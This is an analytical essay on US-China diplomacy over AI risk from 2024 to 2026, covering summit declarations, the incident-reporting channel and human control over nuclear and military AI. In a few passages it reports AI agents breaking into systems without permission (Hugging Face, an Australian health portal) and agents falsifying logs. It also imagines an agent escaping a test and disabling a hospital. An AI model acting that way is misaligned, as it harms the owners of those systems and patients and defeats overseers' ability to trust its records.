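Some Americans are similarly suspicious of China. The Los Angeles Times reported that Washington came to regret earlier deals on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity, believing the deals had put American companies at a disadvantage. On this view, Beijing might again present itself as the weaker party to win larger concessions.

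American officials disagree about whether the Chinese delegation was really so unconcerned about runaway AI. Sullivan thought Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task, so losing control of it seemed a remote problem to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that China was as uninterested in such systems, or as unaware of their risks, as it claimed. He argued that China had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, and that its technologists followed American work closely. Both men could be right if China's engineers were more worried than its diplomats.

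China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which included a warning about the control of AI, only six months before the talks in Geneva. Perhaps its government never took that warning very seriously, or perhaps it did but cared more about chips. Either way, its signature was a poor guide to what its officials would want to discuss there.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thought that holding separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere of the US-China AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. But RSIS (2024), a Singaporean institute of international studies, argued that governments cannot fully separate AI talks from the rest of their relationship. Moving chips to another meeting would also remove the subject China most wanted to discuss, giving it less reason to attend.

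### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI in 2024, an American one before Geneva and a Chinese one after it. The United States negotiated the first with more than 120 countries, including China and Russia, according to Lederer (2024), in *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is...* The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March, with China among the 123 co-sponsors.

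The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports that the American representative spoke of AI's "many existential challenges" when she introduced the resolution. But much of the resolution is about using AI to reduce poverty, improve health and help developing countries. It encourages governments to develop rules for safe AI but doesn't require any particular rule.

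The Chinese resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, repeats the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and the warning about AI without adequate safeguards, but it is mainly about the gap between rich and poor countries. It encourages developed countries to provide training and knowledge, as well as technology on terms that both sides accept. It does not cover military uses of AI.

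The United States supported this resolution too, including its call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the Americans for their help but criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He did not think such measures fostered an inclusive business environment. The Treasury issued its final rule that October.

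ABC News took the two resolutions as evidence that the rivals were cooperating on important first steps. The rivals did cooperate on the drafting, and each helped the other to a diplomatic success. But this cooperation was much easier than what the Americans had attempted in Geneva, because neither resolution required its supporters to settle the dispute over chips or reveal anything about their most advanced models.

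In November 2024 Biden and Xi also agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal", but TAG24 reported that little further cooperation had followed by May 2026.

### Paris and the lapse of the channel

After a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, France and India co-chaired the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Sixty countries, including China, signed its statement, but the United States and Britain refused, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mainly about wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and energy use. Its signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing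 was to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see.

The two countries that refused seem to have had opposite reasons, as the Law Gazette pointed out. Britain complained that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and avoided harder questions of national security. The United States gave no official reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He said excessive regulation could kill the industry. The German broadcaster DW reported that he also warned governments against cheap technology that would chain them to an "authoritarian master", apparently meaning China.

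Vance's speech helps explain why the Trump administration did not continue the Geneva talks. Sullivan said he had urged the incoming team to take them up, but that it favoured a more laissez-faire approach. Sullivan was defending his own project, but the speech supports his account. An administration that saw regulation as a greater threat than AI itself, and China as a rival to beat, had little reason to discuss shared limits with Beijing. The Geneva meeting had also produced nothing the new administration would lose by ending the talks.

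The channel seems to have lapsed through neglect. In April 2025 the Trump administration had still not said whether it would continue the dialogue, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the talks planned for September would be the first official US-China AI dialogue under Trump.

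Unofficial contacts lasted longer. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks on AI since October 2019, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. China Focus argues that such contacts survived because, unlike U.S.–China climate cooperation, they never depended on support from political leaders. That independence also means the researchers can develop proposals but cannot commit their governments to them.

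### Delhi and the fading language of risk

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026). When the organisers issued the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February, 86 countries had signed it, including the United States and China (Malay Mail, 2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) later listed 90 countries as signatories, among them Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

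Malay Mail reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and it welcomes or takes note of several projects, such as a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy and a network of scientific institutions.

The three summit texts can help show whether agreement about the danger was growing.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | Delhi, 2026 |
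|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed | 28 | 60 | 90 |
| United States | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| China | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Times "risk" appears, in any form | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Most serious harm mentioned | "Catastrophic" harm | Harm to information integrity | None |
| Mentions problems of control | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions cyber or biological dangers | Both | Neither | Neither |

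The number of signatories more than tripled while the warnings disappeared. In Delhi, the governments came closest to discussing danger when they said that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects". They also called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, dropping "safe" from the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" that both UN resolutions and the Paris statement had used. Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025.

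This does not prove that governments had become less afraid. Britain organised its summit around safety, while France and India were more interested in economic benefits and access for poorer countries, so declarations from their summits would naturally contain fewer warnings. Many of the countries that joined later have no company building the most advanced models, and may worry more about being left without useful AI than about losing control of it.

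But the longer list of signatories doesn't show a growing consensus about the danger either. Ninety countries agreed that AI should be useful and secure, which hardly any government would dispute. In 2023, 28 countries supported the claim that AI could be catastrophic, but neither the Paris nor the Delhi text repeated it. Britain refused to sign in Paris, complaining about how the text handled hard questions of national security. It signed in Delhi, although the Delhi text addresses those questions no better.

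A host that wants the leading AI power to sign also has a reason to weaken the language. The United States could not veto the Paris statement, which the others signed without it, but its absence was embarrassing. The Delhi declaration supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation", which is much closer to what Vance had wanted in Paris. India may have chosen this wording to please Washington. That is an obvious possibility, but there is no direct evidence for it.

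The Delhi declaration was also a poor predictor of what the American government would do next. The declaration never mentioned risk, but in May 2026, less than three months after endorsing it, the government was discussing an emergency channel for AI with Beijing.

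## Why did Washington and Beijing start talking in 2026, and what did they agree?

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The two governments began discussing an emergency channel within weeks of the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it was so powerful. People across the industry and the US government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, financial institutions and healthcare systems, the Los Angeles Times reported. On the Sunday before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted an AI channel like those it already had with China on other sensitive subjects, but that its form was "yet to be determined".

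Mythos seems to have put AI on the summit's agenda, but it did not bring about the summit itself, since Trump had accepted Xi's invitation in 2025. The two governments were still quarrelling over many other issues. Around the time of the visit, Washington sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that had helped Iran strike American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. In a memo, his office said they cheaply copied the performance of the best American models and removed the safeguards, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this.

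Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, presented the visit as a set of historic deals for American workers, farmers and industry. In the following days Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks.

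Gabriel Wildau, a China analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, found only "minor inconsistencies" between the two governments' accounts of the summit, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The inconsistencies concerned farm goods, tariffs and rare earths. For example, China had not confirmed that it would buy more than $17 billion of American farm products a year.

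### The summer incidents and the Washington summit

Over the summer, AI agents entered several systems without permission. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. OpenAI agents also got into several US government websites, and similar reports about other laboratories followed, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

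These incidents did not start the talks, because the two governments had already agreed to a dialogue in May and the White House already wanted a channel. But they probably helped turn the idea into an agreement. In the spring, officials worried mainly about what people could do with a model like Mythos. By September they had examples of agents breaking into systems that nobody meant them to attack, which is the kind of accident where a warning between governments is most useful.

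On 20 September Treasury Secretary Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, covers AI in one sentence at the end. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel during these meetings.

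Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments described the results on AI in almost the same words. The White House wrote that they had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported an agreement on a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits". Both governments also announced a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and Xinhua reported that it would be in November. This was an improvement on the Geneva talks of 2024, after which neither government announced a date for another meeting.

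The accounts differed over the name of the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported. Chinese officials kept writing "artificial intelligence". When reporters asked about the difference, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, but it did not confirm that Xi had agreed to anything.

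This doesn't affect how a channel would work, but it is a reason to be careful with either government's account of what the leaders agreed in private. It matters more for what Trump later announced about Shenzhen.

The leaders' remarks were friendly but vague. According to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but could do more together, and that each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. The last part was probably a complaint about export controls. Xi also wanted the two countries to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking. But he said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China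 AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

It is unclear how many times the dialogue has met. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counted the New York talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation arrangements. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the American administration, described the talks planned for November as the first.

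### Did the November round take place?

Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Besides the warnings, he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This exchange could be more useful than the channel, because better testing might prevent accidents that the channel could only be used to report. But it was still only an expectation, and Bessent described the channel itself as still being set up, more than six weeks after the two governments had agreed to it.

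Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

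Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent told CNBC the same day that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

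Trump's words were a real change, since he had been reluctant to add guardrails two months earlier, but they are weak evidence of an agreement. Xi reportedly spoke about communication and coordination, which need not involve any new rule. Trump had also announced in September that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", and Beijing never confirmed it.

The round of talks was due by November, but by 21 November there was no public sign that officials had met separately on AI. The Korea Times had understood the White House to mean that the round would be the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, it produced a general appeal from Xi and an announcement without details from Trump.

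Officials may have met in private, and they still had the last days of the month to meet. But both governments had publicised similar meetings, and a successful first meeting on AI would have been at least as good news. The Pentagon reported that a working group on military crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China's commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the two countries' new Board of Trade had met by video six days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

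Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA before Shenzhen that the most realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no breakthrough, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. The leaders' remarks in Shenzhen don't show that the two governments had started even the conversation Bresnick described.

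The incident channel does not seem to have been working either. On 19 November The Straits Times said the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, but that its scope and operation were still unclear. That is weaker than their September promise to establish one. Veja expected them to settle the details within days. Even without the channel, the two governments could have warned each other through their embassies.

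### How the channel would handle a disabled hospital

Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory escapes from a test one evening and enters a Chengdu hospital's network. By morning the hospital's systems are down, and its doctors are cancelling operations and sending ambulances elsewhere. Chinese investigators trace the activity to servers in the United States, and it looks to them like an American cyberattack. The channel would let someone in Washington tell someone in Beijing that no government had ordered it.

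First, officials in Washington have to know about a serious incident. Paul Triolo, who specialises in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring the main AI companies to report such incidents. The September announcements did not include this requirement.

A California law of 2025 partly fills the gap on the American side. It requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. So the laboratory might not have to report the Chengdu case if no patient was harmed, and even the 24-hour deadline would leave Beijing uninformed for a day. The law also does not require the company to tell the White House.

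The two governments have not published a threshold for how serious an incident must be before they pass it on, and experts suggest different ones. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

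If the laboratory notices on Monday night, a warning is due at once under Triolo's trigger, while the hospital may still have time to disconnect its systems. Under Chan's example, it would be due only on Tuesday, after the damage. But if the laboratory notices nothing until Wednesday, the threshold makes no difference. The warning then depends on how well American companies monitor their own agents, which a communication line between governments cannot improve.

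A low threshold would make the channel less credible if governments routinely ignored it. Triolo's trigger covers access in either country, so Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the break-in at Hugging Face, in which American agents attacked an American company. An administration seems unlikely to do this willingly. Chan's higher threshold is probably easier to keep to.

Sisson also distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, VOA reported. The Chengdu case is an accident. If criminals instead used the same American model to hold the hospital to ransom, Washington might know nothing about it, and Beijing would be asking for help with an investigation, which is different from answering a warning.

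Who would take the call is also unsettled. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but a treasury secretary and a vice-premier are unlikely to be on call at night. Triolo thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Sisson thought an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders, but she did not say whether an incident at one hospital would qualify. Calling the president would be excessive for a brief failure at one hospital, but not for failures at fifty hospitals in a province.

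It is also unclear whether Beijing would answer a hotline call. In August 2022 it suspended a hotline with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, according to UA.News. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but they made little use of it. A misunderstanding over an AI incident would be most dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, and past practice suggests that this is also when the line is most likely to be out of use.

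Finally, the two governments have published no rules about what each may conceal. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of notifications they would give each other. In the Chengdu case, Washington would want to hide how capable the model was and which weakness it had found, because Chinese intelligence could use both. But the hospital would need to know about the weakness to repair it. Beijing might not want to admit how easily one agent had disabled a hospital. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

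Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could still claim that an agent had done it by accident. Washington could support its account by handing over the agent's logs and helping to restore the hospital's systems. But agents can falsify logs, as those at Hugging Face did, so an honest government might pass on a false record without knowing it.

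Even a short warning with few details would give Beijing another explanation to check before it retaliated, and Washington would give up very little by sending it.

### Fear, trade or terrorists?

The timing is the best evidence that fear of AI started the talks. In the autumn of 2025, the two countries already had a trade truce, an agreement to hold back further tariffs and restrictions. Relations were calmer, but the two governments held no official AI talks for months. The White House became interested in a channel for such talks only after the alarm over Mythos.

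That alarm may have been fear of the United States rather than of AI itself. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", meaning that they despaired of catching up. A Chinese official who learns that an American company has an extraordinary hacking tool has good reason to fear the United States, even if he never expects a machine to escape human control. Either fear would make him want a way to talk to Washington.

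The agreement only partly addresses the fear of Mythos. People were alarmed by what an attacker could do with the model, and a promise to report incidents does little to stop a deliberate attack. The channel is much better suited to problems like the summer's runaway agents. Bessent named uncontrollable agents as a subject for future talks, according to Yeni Şafak.

The wish to protect the trade détente explains other features of the talks. Officials first discussed AI during trade negotiations, led by the same two men, and China's commerce ministry announced the result. AI was one of eight outcomes that Beijing listed after the Washington summit, along with the tariff cuts and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. A dialogue on AI gave both leaders another success to announce while giving up almost nothing.

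Two-country talks also suited Beijing's wish for recognition, because they treat China as an equal in AI even though it trails the United States. Wildau told Michigan Public that Xi wanted to present China as an equal partner, while Trump presented himself as "a master negotiator". In May the White House described the new relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September it had added "respect", a word Chinese officials also use when describing the AI dialogue.

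Beijing's behaviour in November also supports this explanation. At Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials had turned a conversation about AI risk into one about export controls. In Shenzhen they had a new grievance, because Washington had tightened its chip rules three days earlier and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. But the Chinese readout included an appeal for AI safety and did not mention chips. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that this was unsurprising, because Beijing was concentrating on the broader direction of relations. China may also have become more worried about AI, but Zhu's explanation is simpler.

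Still, if the two governments had only wanted a friendly summit, they could have chosen easier subjects than AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told The Straits Times that farm trade was relatively straightforward to advance compared with AI and chips. The trade setting may also be weaker evidence of motive than it seems, because Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China and would probably have handled AI anyway.

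The third explanation is that both governments want to keep dangerous models from terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. They can discuss this fear most easily because neither gains if a criminal gang obtains a cyberweapon or a terrorist group learns to make a pathogen. The South China Morning Post reported in May that both countries were worried about such misuse. Bessent's list for future talks included the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, and Xi spoke in Washington of working together to prevent misuse.

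But very little of what they agreed deals with that problem. An agreement against non-state groups might include common rules for guarding models against theft, limits on publishing the most dangerous models, or an exchange of intelligence about people trying to misuse them. The September announcements contained none of these. Bessent's hope of exchanging testing methods comes closest, since good tests could reveal, before a company releases a model, that it can help make weapons.

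The two governments also disagree about where the danger comes from. On 20 November, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Kratsios memo had similarly accused Chinese actors of removing safeguards from copied American models. If Washington regards Chinese companies as a source of dangerous AI, it will hesitate to give Beijing detailed advice on how to test for it.

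Fear of AI probably explains why the talks began in 2026, since the détente alone had not produced any. The détente seems to have shaped the form of the talks more than fear did, and it may decide how long they last. The trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027. If it collapses and officials keep building the channel, that will be good evidence that fear is now enough to keep them talking. If Beijing instead suspends the dialogue, as it suspended the hotline in 2022, the AI talks will look more like a benefit of good relations.

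### Different fears and no slowdown

Much of the disagreement over what to fear comes from different views of the AI race. The leading American companies want to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually defined as a model that can do any intellectual task a person can. Chinese companies, with their government's encouragement, have concentrated on using AI in factories, robots and other products. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe there are "multiple races".

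This gives Beijing a convenient argument that the United States has created the danger and should be the one to stop, because only American companies are trying to build a system that might escape control. Many Americans reply that China would race for AGI too if it had enough computing power. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that people in the American AI community believe so strongly in AGI that they can't believe China isn't focused on it too. Some of them wonder whether Beijing has a secret programme. Assurances from China that it isn't racing would therefore do little to slow the Americans.

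Xi's appeals to keep AI under human control overlap with Bessent's worry about uncontrollable agents. But the two governments can sign the same sentence about human control without agreeing on which systems it covers, because the term can mean different things. An American safety researcher may mean that a very capable system cannot resist its developers. Given the priorities that the state security minister has set out, a Chinese security official may be thinking more about who controls what AI tells the public.

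Neither government accepted a slowdown. The published results of the September summit contain no limit on training, computing power or the release of models. At the press conference where he announced joint guardrails, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He also promised to keep building data centres, although voters in both parties had shown in that month's midterm elections that they opposed unrestrained construction.

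Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage the risks jointly while the United States kept its technological advantage. That fairly describes what Trump and Bessent have said. This arrangement is less attractive to China, which would help make the race safer while remaining in second place.

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation, VOA reported. He still thought a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence between them. Xi has not proposed that either country stop or slow AI development. In Washington he asked for more cooperation and fewer barriers, which would help China move faster.

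## Have the powers accepted limits on AI in nuclear and military decisions?

The clearest limit on AI that Washington and Beijing have both endorsed concerns nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China confirmed both points, more briefly, in its own readout.

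### What the nuclear promise leaves open

The promise covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not the information and advice behind it. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports, with 95 percent confidence, that forty missiles are on their way. The president has perhaps ten minutes to respond. If he orders a counterattack, a human has made the decision and the United States has kept its promise, even though he had little information besides the system's report.

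Human judgement has already mattered at this earlier stage. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few, and he correctly reported a false alarm. The 2024 promise would not stop the United States or China from giving a job like Petrov's to an AI model.

AI could also advise leaders on targets. It might estimate which enemy missiles would survive a first strike, predict the enemy's reply and draw up three plans. A leader would still choose among them, but if all three began with an attack on the enemy's command posts, the AI's plans would already have determined much of the decision.

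Biden and Xi also didn't agree on how to check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but a command system that needs a human order may look the same from outside as one that doesn't. Neither government is likely to show the other its software, because knowing how a command system works would help an enemy disable it. The Slovak newspaper Pravda's report *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* noted that it was unclear whether talks or measures would follow, but called the statement a first step on two subjects where the countries had been making no progress.

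### The understanding that Bessent described

Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen two years later, though the evidence is much thinner. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that they had reached an agreement on military AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He described it in three ways: humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

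The broad version of the rule requires a human to take part in every military decision an AI system makes, down to which truck a drone should attack. The narrow version applies only to major operations and could leave smaller decisions to machines.

China's published account doesn't confirm either version. The readout of 19 November includes Xi's general appeal for human control of AI, much like the September readout, but doesn't mention weapons, armed forces or military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) put Xi's appeal beside Bessent's claim as though both described one agreement, but a government can want people to control AI in general without accepting a rule about how its army launches attacks.

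No White House text appears to record the understanding either. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reported that he also told Fox News the two countries would work together on sensible rules. Neither remark was specifically about the military.

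The best support for Bessent's account comes from a weapons conference in Geneva that week. American delegates told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian. The subject probably came up in Shenzhen, but the delegates claimed only that the two leaders had discussed it.

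Beijing published the nuclear promise in 2024, when Biden had little time left in office, and it had more reason to please Trump in 2026. Its silence this time therefore makes it more likely that Bessent described a general exchange as an agreement, though Beijing might simply prefer to keep military promises quiet. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, what counted as "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance.

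### A drone swarm and a missile defence

Suppose a colonel orders 200 drones to find and destroy the air-defence radars along a coast. Within ten minutes they identify 60 possible targets. The colonel approved the launch, so a human was involved in the operation, even if the drones choose every target themselves.

The broad version seems to require more. If someone has to approve each target, one operator would have ten seconds for each, and ten operators sharing the work would have 100 seconds, which might be enough to notice that a supposed radar is a fishing boat. But if the enemy jams the radio link, the operators can't approve anything, and the drones must either abort or attack without approval. This is one reason armed forces want autonomous weapons.

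Human involvement can also become a formality without any swarm. The Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, Antena 3 reported, and the United States has used AI to help select targets in that war. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. A rule that a human must be involved would allow a single officer to review them all, who could do little more than approve the AI's suggestions, or fifty officers, who would have over an hour for each target.

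The word "major" causes a different problem. An attack by 200 drones on another country's coast is surely major, but if twenty junior officers each release ten drones, no single launch has to look major, even though the damage may be the same. A government could also call the whole war the major operation, which its president approved, and treat everything after that approval as detail.

Missile defence raises the opposite difficulty, because a strict rule on human involvement could get people killed. If a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 30 kilometres away, travelling at one kilometre per second, the crew has 30 seconds to identify it and fire. Navies therefore have guns that can detect, identify and shoot at missiles automatically once a sailor has switched them on. If switching the system on an hour earlier counts as involvement, the rule changes nothing. If someone must approve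 each shot, a crew facing several missiles at once may die before it can approve them all, and navies are unlikely to accept such a rule.

But automatic defences can kill the wrong people. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Soldiers were involved, but they had about a minute to decide and trusted the system's classification. In a crisis over Taiwan, a similar mistake could start the war that the defence was meant to prevent. It is also hard to say whether firing one interceptor is a "major military action" until its consequences are known.

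A more useful rule might allow machines to fire at incoming missiles by themselves but require a person to approve each attack on a crewed ship, aircraft or building. The two sides would know what they had promised, but they would still struggle to verify compliance, since a software update could remove the need for approval without changing anything visible on the weapon.

### The three-power declaration

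On the same day, 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way meeting of American, Chinese and Russian leaders. Their joint declaration did not mention AI. The text Beijing released, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains four short points. The leaders committed themselves to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined fuel and objected to what they saw as abuses by the International Criminal Court. In the final point, they repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement on nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

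The White House and the Russian foreign ministry published similar versions of the peace declaration. The key difference was the order in which they listed the leaders and countries, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). There is therefore little doubt about what the three leaders accepted, whereas the understanding on military AI is less clear.

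The declaration contains no cap on nuclear warheads, no plan to negotiate one and no date for the promised dialogue. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February. In May Trump had proposed that the United States, Russia and China all cap their warheads, and said Xi had responded very positively, according to the Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). China has long refused such negotiations because its arsenal is much smaller. The Pentagon estimates that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have over 5,000.

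On his way home, Trump said it was very hard to get someone with 4,000 nuclear weapons to give up half of them, UDN reported. Putin admitted that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, welcomed the words on nuclear war but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy".

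The three countries had promised more in January 2022, in a joint statement with Britain and France. That statement used the same phrase about nuclear war and reaffirmed the five governments' legal duty to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. They also said that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at one another and that they intended to strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use, according to Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on special alert.

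Unintended use is the nuclear danger that AI is most likely to make worse, and the leaders in Shenzhen did not repeat the commitment to prevent it. They also left out an earlier promise by the United States and China to keep nuclear decisions in human hands. Russia had not been party to that promise, and one more sentence would have extended it to the three largest nuclear powers. The leaders' shared fear of AI was not strong enough to get even this existing promise into the text, perhaps because Moscow objected or because nobody suggested it.

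### Votes and signatures

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have also produced non-binding principles for governments to endorse. In The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China were among about 60 countries that endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed text that included human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden on a similar commitment.

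At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles. These included clear chains of command and human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Neither the United States nor China signed.

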